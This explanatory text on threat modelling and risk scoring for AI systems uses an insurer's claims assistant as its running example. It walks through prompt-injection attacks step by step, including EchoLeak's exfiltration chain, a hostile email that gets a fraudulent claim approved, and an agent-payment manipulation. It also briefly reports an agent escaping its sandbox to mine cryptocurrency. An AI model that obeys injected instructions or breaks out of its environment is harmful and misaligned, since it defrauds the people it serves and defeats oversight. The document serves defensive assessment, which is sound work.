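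MITRE's ATLAS draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by *red teams*, people who attack a system to test it. It borrows its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of conventional attacks, and divides an attack into the steps an intruder takes. Since September 2025 it has also labelled each technique by the kind of evidence for it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real incident. The September 2025 version had 66 techniques and only 33 case studies. MITRE now issues a new version every month (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so an assessor should write down which one they used.

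OWASP ranks the ten risks that it considers most serious for applications built on language models. For the 2025 edition, OWASP relied on brainstorming, votes and comments from practitioners. The current list, which OWASP (2026) published in August, also uses data from thousands of incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
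2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Not everything that goes wrong in AI applications is an AI-specific threat. In improper output handling, for example, other software uses the model's output without checking it. Programmers made the same mistake with other programs long before language models existed.

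The ranking is also a poor guide to likelihood. Prompt injection is still first although few incidents have become public. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's explanation is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rare. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a sponsor of the project, says in OWASP's (2026) announcement that expert opinion and incident data match most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity also helped MITRE write its techniques for agents, so Bargury knows the subject well but has a commercial interest in it.

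The catalogues can classify the same threat differently. Suppose a fraudster's email persuades the insurer's claims assistant to approve a false claim for 500 euros. Vassilev and colleagues would classify this as indirect prompt injection, under integrity violations. In ATLAS it becomes at least two steps, "LLM Prompt Injection" followed by "AI Agent Tool Invocation". On OWASP's list it falls under both prompt injection, because the email manipulates the assistant, and excessive agency, because the assistant's power to approve claims lets the attack cost the insurer money. An assessor who copied all of these entries into one register would count a single threat several times.

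OWASP has a separate top ten for agents, which overlaps with its list for language models. The agent list includes an entry for "rogue agents", whereas Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an attacker. An assessor's choice of catalogue therefore affects which threats they find and what they call them.

### EchoLeak

The replacement test gives a clear answer for a single weakness, but real attacks often combine several. One example is EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier as a threat to stored conversations. Researchers at Aim Security built a working version in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. The two companies made it public on 11 June.

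*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which an employee receives an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. The email gets past Microsoft's filter for such instructions because it seems to address the human reader. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files, follows the instructions, and puts confidential details into a web address in its answer.

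Microsoft also removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The attacker has Copilot present the address as an image, which the employee's browser tries to load without a click. A browser rule blocks images from unknown sites but allows a Microsoft Teams service, so the attacker routes the request through that service. The service then fetches the attacker's address, and the confidential details arrive in the attacker's server logs.

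Reddy and Gujral match each step to entries in OWASP's 2023 list for language models and its 2021 list for ordinary web applications. The second column below shows the results of the replacement test.

| Step | Would the weakness exist without a model? | Language model list | Web application list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email contains instructions | No | Prompt injection | Injection |
| Copilot retrieves the email with internal files | Partly | Excessive agency | Broken access control, insecure design |
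| The filter misses the link | Yes | Insecure output handling | Injection, insecure design |
| The screen loads the image automatically | Yes | Sensitive information disclosure | Server-side request forgery, or none |
| The Teams service fetches the address | Yes | Insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure | Server-side request forgery, insecure design |

It is better to test each step of EchoLeak separately and record the attack as a *mixed attack path*, a sequence of conventional and AI-specific steps towards one harm. Tested as a whole, EchoLeak is AI-specific, since an ordinary email program would never have obeyed the message. That result is correct but not very helpful, because three of the five steps depend on conventional weaknesses, and fixing the last of these would have stopped the data from leaking.

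Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw as critical and called it "AI command injection", according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft found no sign that anybody had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral present it as the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a live product. But the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, had already seen such attacks on a dozen products, all of which combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The claims assistant has the same combination, since it reads private records and strangers' emails and could send data out in its replies to customers.

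### The attacks on Ray clusters

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across a cluster of computers. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) summarises attacks on Ray that MITRE calls ShadowRay. Part of Ray accepts computing jobs over a network, and it did not check whether the sender had permission to submit them. People disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability or a feature, so security scans did not cover it. Over seven months, unknown attackers ran their own jobs on other organisations' clusters, stole sensitive information and used the computers to mine cryptocurrency. One estimate puts the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion, but Colter and colleagues do not explain how it was calculated.

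This attack is entirely conventional by the replacement test, because the missing check would have been just as dangerous on a weather-forecasting cluster. ATLAS still rightly includes it among attacks on AI systems, because a conventional break-in that lets someone run jobs on a training cluster may also let them copy the model or poison its training data. An AI specialist who tested only the models would have overlooked the missing check, as would a conventional security team that relied on its scanner.

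### Is AI security part of cybersecurity?

ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, and there is a good case for this. AI systems are software and inherit its weaknesses, including its dependence on third-party components. The usual vocabulary of assets, threats and controls still works. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies of real vulnerabilities which suggest that organisations should look at data, models, software, networks and storage together. Conventional catalogues are also adding the new attacks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the October 2026 edition of ATT&CK added techniques that focus on AI.

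Security engineers normally expect to find a flaw, repair it and confirm that the repair works. None of these steps is reliable with a trained model, which is one reason to treat AI security as a separate discipline. Modern cryptography often rests on proofs that hold under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs of security. Some defences also face mathematical limits on how well they can work. Developers therefore adopt defences that seem to work, until somebody finds a way past them. Testing these defences takes knowledge of statistics that many security teams lack. *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study by Grant Thornton UK and Manchester Metropolitan University that the UK government commissioned, reports interviews with only five clients, in insurance, banking and media,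 but the result is not surprising. Some clients did not know that they were using AI, and the others lacked the expertise to assess it.

This is a serious objection to the word "subset", because the word may lead a company to think that its current staff and scanners are enough. But it doesn't show that AI security lies outside cybersecurity. Security teams have always protected systems used by people, whom they can't repair or fully test either. No patch can guarantee that a payroll clerk will never believe a phishing email, so companies limit what a deceived clerk can do. OWASP similarly advises assuming that prompt injection will eventually succeed and restricting what the model can reach.

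Treating AI security as a separate discipline is a problem because attackers can exploit AI-specific and conventional weaknesses together. If one team had owned Copilot's language model and another had owned the Teams service, each could have approved its own part and EchoLeak would still have worked. Cunningham and Dotter, who work on ATLAS, don't argue for separation either. They write that traditional security models "remain essential" but miss some of the attack paths that AI creates, and MITRE publishes ATLAS in a form that people can combine with ATT&CK.

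ETSI's position seems better for planning an assessment, as long as the insurer brings in specialists. Cryptography has its own mathematics and experts, but companies still list a stolen encryption key in the same register as a stolen laptop. The insurer should likewise list a poisoned classifier in the same register as conventional threats.

### An attacker who uses AI

Criminals also use AI to attack systems that contain no AI. The October 2026 edition of ATT&CK includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, and it has new entries for techniques that AI makes possible and for techniques that target AI.

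The replacement test applies to the victim's model, not the attacker's. A criminal might use a language model to write a convincing email that gets a password from an insurer's claims handler. This threat is conventional because it would remain if the insurer had no AI. The insurer needs the same defences as before, such as a login that requires more than a password. AI may help the criminal write a thousand such emails in good Dutch, which affects the likelihood of the threat and can be a reason to reassess the risk. A company with no AI of its own still has to take this into account.

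### Harm without an attacker

A model can cause a threat without a malicious person behind it, just as human error or equipment failure can. NCSC-IE describes a 2025 case in which an autonomous agent began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Its developers, who were building a platform called the Agentic Learning Ecosystem, noticed unusual network traffic and reported that the agent had used insecure connections to get out of its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. In July 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing took harmful actions against a real software project and its maintainer.

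These threats are AI-specific under the replacement test, because ordinary software does not devise a plan its programmers never wrote. But not every harmful mistake by a model is a security matter. NCSC-IE also describes how the American property company Zillow lost about $300 million after its pricing model overvalued houses in a fast-changing market. The model stayed within its permissions and nobody tampered with it, so this was a failure of accuracy. The mining agent's behavior was a security failure even without an intruder, because the agent broke out of its environment and took computing power it had no permission to use.

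If the claims assistant approves 500 euros for a claim it should have refused, a handler who looks at the record may not be able to tell at first whether the customer's email contained a hidden instruction or the model made a mistake. A filter that searches emails for malicious text would help only if there was a hidden instruction, while the 500-euro limit caps the loss on that claim in either case. The assessor should therefore list the model itself as a possible cause of harm, alongside the fraudster and the careless administrator.

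## Finding threats of both kinds with one threat model

An assessor who tries to list threats from memory will forget some. A *threat model* is a structured description of a system, the ways somebody could attack it and the defences against each attack. Security teams made threat models long before they had to protect language models, and most of the procedure works unchanged for AI systems.

### Drawing the system

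The first step is to draw a *data flow diagram*, which shows outside parties (people and other systems), processes that work on data, stores that keep it, and the flows between them. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes one for a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. That diagram has 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 outside parties. In the claims assistant, the customer is an outside party, the language model and the fraud classifier are processes, and the search index and the claims database are stores.

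Drawing the flows also helps check the inventory for gaps. The application server needs a credential to show the payment system that an approval comes from the assistant, but the insurer's inventory has no row for that credential.

The second step is to mark *trust boundaries*, the lines between zones with different privileges. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) divides a healthcare assistant into eight zones, treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path, and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. That assumption is risky when a language model reads the data. The flow from the insurer's own search index to the assistant looks internal, but a stranger may have written the text. It is safer to base trust in a text on who wrote it than on where the insurer keeps it.

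The third step is to ask what could go wrong at each element and each crossing. The fourth is to record the existing defence against each threat, or that there is none.

### The six STRIDE categories

Many teams use STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat, for the third step. The table applies it to three parts of the claims assistant.

| Category | Meaning | Models | Search index | Agent's tools |
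|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fake service poses as the supplier's and collects the insurer's prompts | A fraudster's email appears to come from a repair firm | A thief uses the assistant's credential |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | An intruder edits the classifier's training data | An intruder rewrites a policy document to cover more damage | An intruder changes the amount in an approval |
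| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | No record shows which version of a model made a decision | No record shows which emails the assistant retrieved | The log shows an approval but not the text that led to it |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | Somebody works out whose claims were in the training data | A search returns another customer's email | The assistant reads a neighbour's record and quotes it in a reply |
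| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A short email causes hours of computation | Thousands of junk emails crowd out the useful ones | Repeated lookups overload the claims database |
| Elevation of privilege | Doing more than one's permissions allow | A jailbreak gets around the model's restrictions | A customer's email works as an instruction | A customer causes a payment that only the insurer may approve |

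Prompt injection is hard to place in STRIDE's six categories because the fraudster can use a real name, alters no stored data, and gets the assistant to use only permissions it already has. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, classify it as elevation of privilege because getting around a model's guardrails gives an attacker powers they should not have. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks on agents, while *LLM in the Middle* (2025) keeps the original six and reinterprets each one for language models.

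Other threats fit the six categories badly because the attacker does nothing forbidden. A claimant who words a false claim to get a low fraud score is entitled to write the claim. Someone copying a model through its answers may ask only permitted questions. Data poisoning is ordinary tampering if an intruder edits the training file, but a fraudster who poisons the data by filing dozens of honest claims naming one repair firm has not tampered with anything. When a model approves a bad claim by mistake, there is no attacker, so going through the categories will not bring the threat to mind.

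A threat that fits no category is easier to miss than one that fits two, which the assessor will still find. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three published methods for AI systems on the AI parts of the email-reading system and compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list for language models. Nine of the list's ten entries applied. The method based on STRIDE covered three and left out prompt injection, although the system reads emails from strangers. The other two covered four each, including prompt injection. None of the methods produced a threat under supply chain, excessive agency, improper output handling, system prompt leakage or misinformation.

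The researchers studied only one system and decided themselves which threats matched which entries. Their result still suggests that a method with "AI" in its name can leave large gaps, and that an assessor should check the finished list against a catalogue.

### Three adaptations

An assessor using STRIDE-AI works through categories of threat, and one using MAESTRO works through the layers of an agent system. A rule-based framework built on MITRE's ATLAS catalogue starts from engineering evidence, such as configuration files, and rates how far the evidence shows that the system is protected against attacks already in the catalogue.

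**STRIDE-AI** has six phases: defining the scope, finding the assets, modelling the threats, assessing vulnerabilities, attempting to break in, and reporting. In the third phase, the assessor maps the data flows and marks trust boundaries, applies an adapted STRIDE table, draws the possible attacks and chooses defences according to risk scores. (Mauri and Damiani published an unrelated method of the same name in 2021, which extended STRIDE to the data and models used in machine learning.)

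The adapted table gives each category a new meaning. Tampering becomes poisoning of data or models, and information disclosure becomes model inversion. For a combined assessment, the insurer needs both the new meanings and the old ones, because an assessor who looked only for model inversion could miss a search that returns another customer's email.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested the framework on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customer emails. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, in a closed test environment. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten for each of five kinds of attack, and ran each three times. Two reviewers counted an attack as successful if the chatbot left its assigned role, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. The attack success rate was 80%.

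The researchers then removed markup from retrieved documents and put labels around emails to distinguish them from the model's instructions. The rate fell to 15%. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, the attack most relevant to the insurer, it fell from 75% to 10%. Some of these figures must be rounded, since 75% of 30 attempts is not a whole number.

The experiment provides better evidence about the two fixes than about STRIDE-AI. The framework did identify the emails as a danger, but the paper does not compare its results with those of assessors who used ordinary STRIDE or simply read OWASP's list, where prompt injection comes first. It also does not report attacks redesigned to get past the new labels. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot merely wrote something it should not have, such as a statement that it had given a customer administrator rights, but the insurer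 needs to know how often an attack would lead to a payment.

**MAESTRO** is a method for agent systems that Ken Huang published in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025) through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides a system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The table shows where the parts of the claims assistant would fit in these layers.

| Layer | Part of the claims assistant | Example from Huang's list |
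|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Hosted language model | A hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Search index, memory, training data | An attacker poisons the data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software that connects the model to its tools | A library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Application server | An intruder moves from one machine to another |
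| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and test results | Logs expose sensitive data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and security tools across all the layers | An attacker evades an AI tool that looks for intruders |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers and the payment system | Somebody manipulates an agent into misusing its tools |

After listing the threats in each layer, the assessor looks for attacks that cross layers, then rates the risks, plans defences, puts them in place and monitors the system. Huang describes an intruder who breaks into the infrastructure and plants bad data in the agent's store, which poisons the next version of the model. MAESTRO explicitly searches for such mixed attack paths, and this is its main advantage over going through STRIDE one element at a time.

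Huang gives only a few types of cross-layer threat and no procedure for finding them. The seven lists also omit prompt injection, which appears only in a later example about conversational agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2*, released for open review in June 2026, has ten layers in three groups.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used MAESTRO to list 48 threats to AP2, Google's protocol for AI agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf. They then built working attacks on a test system. In one, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The shopping agent has a helper that is supposed to flag any higher limit, but the helper's prompt has been changed so that it accepts excuses. A dishonest shop says that the purchase may need a limit of up to $80, and the shop's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80. The helper gives no warning, and the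 user approves the higher limit. The shop then charges $80, and every digital signature is valid. The attack depends on the weakened helper, the shop's excuse and the tool's price range together, so a separate review of each could miss it.

**The rule-based framework** comes from *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026). An assessor looks for evidence of specific controls in a project's files. For example, a configuration file might show that the software limits how many requests each customer can make. The assessor then scores each control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong).

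Software then combines the scores into a strength for each defence that ATLAS lists. Some controls are mandatory for a defence, and others can substitute for one another:

strength = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest substitute)

If the two mandatory controls score 2 and 1, and the two substitutes score 0 and 2, the strength is min(1, 2) = 1. Each attack technique then gets a feasibility level, where 3 is the easiest for an attacker. If any defence the framework treats as essential has strength 0, the level is 3, however strong the other defences are. The level describes what the evidence shows about protection and is not a probability.

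Huang and colleagues applied this to five open-source AI projects. Public files could provide evidence for 15 of the 62 controls, which was enough to rate 54 ATLAS techniques. They then hypothetically raised up to eight controls per project to the top score and recalculated. The total in the table is the sum of the feasibility levels multiplied by a fixed impact of 2, so the worst possible total is 324.

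| Project | Total before | Total after | Techniques at level 3 before | Techniques at level 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Cassava Example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

The totals fell by 7% to 18%, but every project still had techniques at the highest level because some essential defences were missing. Huang and colleagues also made real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatic bill of materials and a security scan. In each copy, one technique out of 54 dropped one level.

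These results show that the calculation responds to evidence, but not that attacks became harder, since nobody attacked the projects. Most of the 15 controls are ordinary good practice, such as fixing the versions of software components, and none is a defence against prompt injection. Missing evidence counts as a missing control, so a company that keeps its incident plan private looks worse than it is.

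For the formal verification, a program searched for inputs that would break the rules and found none in 302 checks. This establishes that every result stays between 0 and 3, every set of scores gets a result, the rules apply in the intended order, and improving a control never makes an attack look easier. The assessor could still have scored the controls incorrectly (two assessors agreed exactly on 18 of 30 scores), and the chosen controls might not stop the attack.

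A set of rules that put every technique at level 3 regardless of the evidence could pass all the checks. One variant that Huang and colleagues tried, which made every control mandatory, came close to this. All five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements.

The framework suits an insurer that wants to show an auditor why a rating changed. It is less useful for finding threats, because it rates ATLAS techniques one at a time and doesn't connect them into attack paths.

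### Starting from attack scenarios

An assessor can also begin with stories of how things go wrong and look for the places in the system where they could happen. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) is an example. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, published it in February 2025 for the Paris AI summit, and agencies from 18 other countries signed it. It has five scenarios:

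1. An attacker breaks into the infrastructure that hosts or manages the AI system.
2. An attacker gets in through a supplier, for instance by exploiting a flaw in an open-source library.
3. An attacker uses the AI system's connections to reach other systems, for instance through indirect prompt injection.
4. People rely too much on the system, fail to notice odd behaviour, or use AI tools without approval.
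5. An attacker corrupts training data so that the system gives wrong answers.

This list includes both conventional and AI-specific threats, and the third scenario combines them. It also covers suppliers and human failures, where the three methods Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried were weakest. ANSSI also makes some rough judgements, calling an attack on the infrastructure plausible and critical and saying that poisoning training data takes significant effort.

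ANSSI's five scenarios are few enough to discuss with managers who wouldn't read a data flow diagram. But ANSSI offers them as an overview rather than a complete list, and the insurer can't learn from them which of its own connections an attacker could use. The insurer could start with the scenarios and then trace each one through its diagram.

### Two paths to the same payment

Nagaraja and Bahsi do this kind of tracing with *attack trees*. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below it are different ways to reach it. Within a branch, some steps are alternatives, while others are all required. Their tree for interfering with medical treatment includes both prompt injection and the interception of web traffic. Experts have not yet validated the trees, but the technique is useful for following one harm across both kinds of threat.

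Suppose a fraudster wants the insurer to pay 480 euros for a window that never broke. The fraud classifier gives the claim a high score, so the assistant would normally not approve it.

The first path combines conventional and AI-specific threats. It follows the route that the inventory revealed, from a stranger's email to the payment system. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, reports that researchers have demonstrated this pattern against real agents.

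| Step | Would the weakness exist without a model? | What could break the path here |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster sends an email with a hidden instruction to approve the claim, and the index stores it | Yes, any mail archive would store it | Keeping customers' emails out of the index, which would also remove information the assistant needs |
| The fraudster files the claim, and the assistant retrieves the email | Yes, any search could return it | Letting the assistant retrieve only emails that a handler has checked |
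| The language model follows the instruction and ignores the fraud score | No | Filters and labels, which work only some of the time |
| The application server passes the approval on to the payment system | Partly, since ordinary software would approve only what its code allowed | A check of the fraud score outside the model |
| The payment system pays | Yes | A handler's confirmation |

The last defence would break this path more reliably than any other single defence. It requires a handler's confirmation, which the assistant has no means of giving, so it works even when the model follows the email's instructions, provided the handler reads the claim itself and not just the assistant's summary.

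The second path is entirely conventional and doesn't involve the email, the index or the language model. A programmer leaves the assistant's payment credential in a code repository that outside contractors can read. Aviv and colleagues include credentials exposed this way among their 48 threats. A thief finds the credential and uses it to send the payment system an approval for the same false claim. The single defence here is to make the payment system accept the credential only from the application server, so it is useless on the thief's computer.

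Both paths can be written as one condition. Let *E* mean that the email is in the index, *R* that the assistant retrieves it and *O* that the model obeys it. Let *K* mean that the thief has the credential and *U* that it works from the thief's computer. Let *P* mean that the payment system pays without a handler's confirmation. The fraud succeeds if

*P* and [(*E* and *R* and *O*) or (*K* and *U*)]

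Tying the credential to the server makes *U* false but leaves the email path open. A better filter makes *O* less likely but does nothing to stop the thief. Only *P* is necessary for both paths, so requiring a handler's confirmation would block both. But handlers would then have to look at every small claim, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. The threat model also needs at least one more branch, because a thief with a handler's password could give the confirmation too.

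As a cheaper check, the application server could take the fraud score directly from the classifier and refuse to approve any claim that scores above a set level. An email that manipulates the model could then no longer get a high-scoring claim approved. But a false claim with a low score would still get through, and the thief would avoid the check by using the payment system directly.

The diagram should also show where the 500-euro limit applies. If the payment system enforces it, neither the fraudster nor the thief can get more than 500 euros per payment, though either could submit more claims. If the limit exists only in the system prompt, the email might cause the model to ignore it, and it would not restrict the thief at all.

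### Does one model find more than two?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison between one combined threat model and two separate ones. In a good experiment, researchers would give similar teams the same system and the same number of hours. Some teams would build a combined model, while others would divide the work between AI specialists and conventional security staff. The researchers would then count how many planted weaknesses and attack paths each group found.

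The closest evidence comes from Aviv and colleagues, who compared their 48 threats with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis. They ran it once for each of five setups of the payment system, and it produced 124 threats in total. These fully matched 19 of the 48 and partly matched 13. Two outside annotators eventually agreed that the 16 unmatched threats were all valid and distinct. None of the threats the tool produced was new.

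This result gives only limited support for MAESTRO because the researchers' own list was the standard of comparison. The tool could lose points for missing a threat on that list but gain none for finding the threats on it. The researchers also ran each setup only once, so the results don't show what the tool would find on another attempt. Most importantly, both methods covered the whole payment system, so the study compared STRIDE with MAESTRO rather than one combined threat model with separate ones.

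Another of their experiments gives some evidence on whether different techniques find different threats. They built a scanner with three parts: one checks code and configuration, one uses a language model to compare the assumptions built into different components, and one attacks a test copy. They tried it on 18 cases across four setups. In seven cases, one part found the threat in all five runs and the other two never did. All three parts missed the same four cases, which all involved manipulating what an agent reads or does. Using several techniques therefore seems wise, but this doesn't settle whether one team should draw one diagram.

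The argument for a combined model therefore rests mainly on reasoning. As with EchoLeak, two teams could each do their own part well and still miss how their findings connect. The AI team would report the hostile email and the conventional team would report the exposed credential, but neither would have reason to notice that both paths depend on the payment system accepting an approval without a handler.

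However, a single large diagram takes time, and a general security team may hurry over the parts it understands least. Earlier studies that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite found that STRIDE was slow and that analysts using it missed threats, even in systems without AI. The insurer can avoid some of these problems by having the two groups work separately on the same diagram, then meet to trace every route that ends at the payment system or the claims database.

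## Rating likelihood and impact on one scale

The threat model showed two ways for a fraudster to get a false claim paid: a hostile email whose instructions the language model follows, and a stolen payment credential. The insurer needs to know which is worse, but it has different kinds of evidence for each. It can send the assistant a few hundred hostile emails and count how many work. But no test it can run will show how often thieves find credentials in code repositories, so it has to rely on other companies' experience and its own staff's judgement.

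### Rating grids

The simplest tool is a grid. An assessor rates a threat's likelihood and impact as low, medium or high, then reads the overall rating from the cell where the two meet. The insurer's grid might look like this:

| Likelihood in a year | Impact under 10,000 euros | Impact of 10,000 to 250,000 euros | Impact over 250,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 5% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
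| Under 5% | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose the insurer expects hostile emails to succeed about once a year, with a 64% chance of at least one success in a year, and each success costs 30,000 euros. The grid rates this risk as high. The insurer estimates a 3% chance per year that the credential is stolen, at a cost of 800,000 euros, and the grid rates that risk as medium.

A grid is quick to use, and managers understand it without training. Its headings need numbers, because otherwise one assessor's "low" may be another's "medium". Even with numbers, wide bands hide large differences. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives an example in which the likelihood rating "occasional" runs from 0.1% to 10%, so one harm could be almost a hundred times as likely as another with the same rating.

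A grid can also put threats in the wrong order. If the chance of theft rose to 4.9%, the insurer would lose an average of 39,200 euros a year to stolen credentials and 30,000 to hostile emails, yet the emails would still rank high and the theft medium. Some teams replace the words with the numbers 1 to 3 and multiply them. The emails then score 3 × 2 = 6 and the theft 1 × 3 = 3, so the emails look twice as serious only because of the choice of labels. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, cites research in which such grids gave arbitrary and inconsistent results.

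### Severity scores

Security teams already have a numerical scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores run from 0 to 10, and in the current version, 4.0, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and those from 9.0 are critical. The base score reflects fixed features of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether they need an account, and how much damage they could do to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

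None of this measures how often anyone will try to attack the insurer. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the scoring page of the US government's vulnerability database, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". CVSS has further metrics for current threats and for conditions in a particular organisation, but the database's staff do not fill them in. If a vendor announces a flaw and withholds the details, the staff assume the worst and score it 10. Such a flaw may be trivial, and the insurer may not use the affected feature.

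The score is also a codified opinion. NIST (2022) examined how well the equation in version 3 captures the opinions of the experts who maintain it. That is a reasonable check on the equation, but it doesn't show that flaws with higher scores cause more harm.

A separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), rates likelihood. According to Splunk's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, it gives each publicly catalogued flaw a probability, from 0 to 1, that somebody will exploit it within the next 30 days. In Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the system's builders report that the fifth version, released in June 2026, is a 23% improvement over the previous one. The insurer can use EPSS for its application server, whose flaws have catalogue numbers, but it can't look up the chance that an email will fool its assistant, because that depends on the insurer's own system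 prompt, index and permissions.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has extended CVSS to agents with its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The latest version, 0.8, came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The idea is that an agent's freedom to act makes an ordinary flaw more damaging. The assessor starts from the CVSS score and adds an uplift:

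uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor total comes from ten features of the agent, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1:

- autonomy
- access to tools
- control through natural language
- use of context
- unpredictability
- opacity
- lasting memory
- changing identities
- work with other agents
- ability to modify itself

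The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the email injection has a CVSS score of 5.0. The claims assistant gets a full point each for autonomy (it approves payments alone), natural language control, unpredictability and lasting memory. It gets half a point each for tools, context and opacity, and none for the rest, so the total is 5.5. The uplift is 5.0 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 2.7, and with weak defences the final score is 7.7 (high). Strong defences would lower it to 5.1 (medium).

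In a more dramatic example from OWASP, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant through conversation until its answers are inaccurate. The CVSS score is 2.1 (low), the factor total is 6.5 and the final score is 7.1 (high). The total includes a full point for self-modification, one of the ten factors, although OWASP's scoring guide reserves a full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. An assessor who gave half a point instead would get a final score of 6.7, which is medium.

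OWASP warns against averaging the scores because they only rank findings, and the gap between 5 and 6 may not equal the gap between 9 and 10. It also describes the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as a provisional value that its contributors agreed on and that should eventually be corrected using data from real deployments.

The bigger problem for a combined assessment is that, according to OWASP, AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable. If the insurer scored the email with AIVSS and an unpatched server with CVSS, only the email could receive an uplift, and it might rank first just because it was scored on a different scale. Neither score takes much account of likelihood. The threat multiplier reflects whether an exploit exists, not how many people will use it against the insurer next year. AIVSS is still useful for identifying which features of an agent make a flaw worse, and OWASP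 suggests reviewing the factors for that purpose.

### Hazards and threat scores

Khlaaf objects more fundamentally to using such scores for AI. The paper dates from March 2023, before AIVSS and most of today's agents, though it appeared on a preprint server only in June 2026. Khlaaf argues that security protects a system from its surroundings, while safety protects the surroundings from the system. In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a condition that can lead the system to cause harm. CVSS and similar schemes rate weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so they are poor measures of hazards that need no attacker. Khlaaf adds that the scores are subjective and cover individual vulnerabilities rather than the whole design.

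For example, when the claims assistant approves a bad claim by mistake, there may be no vulnerability to score, no matter how much money the insurer loses.

However, a threat can count as one kind of hazard, as Khlaaf also accepts, so a threat model can be part of a wider safety assessment. The insurer could keep CVSS scores as evidence of how easily an intruder could get in, and separately estimate the frequency and cost of each harm, whether or not an attacker causes it. For the model's own mistakes, handlers could recheck a random sample of approved claims to estimate the error rate. Khlaaf's preferred safety framework also needs likelihoods, and the paper leaves open how to find them for AI systems.

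### What an attack success rate can support

An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their goal under stated conditions. It covers only the chance that an attempt works. Likelihood also depends on how often someone tries, which has to be estimated from other sources.

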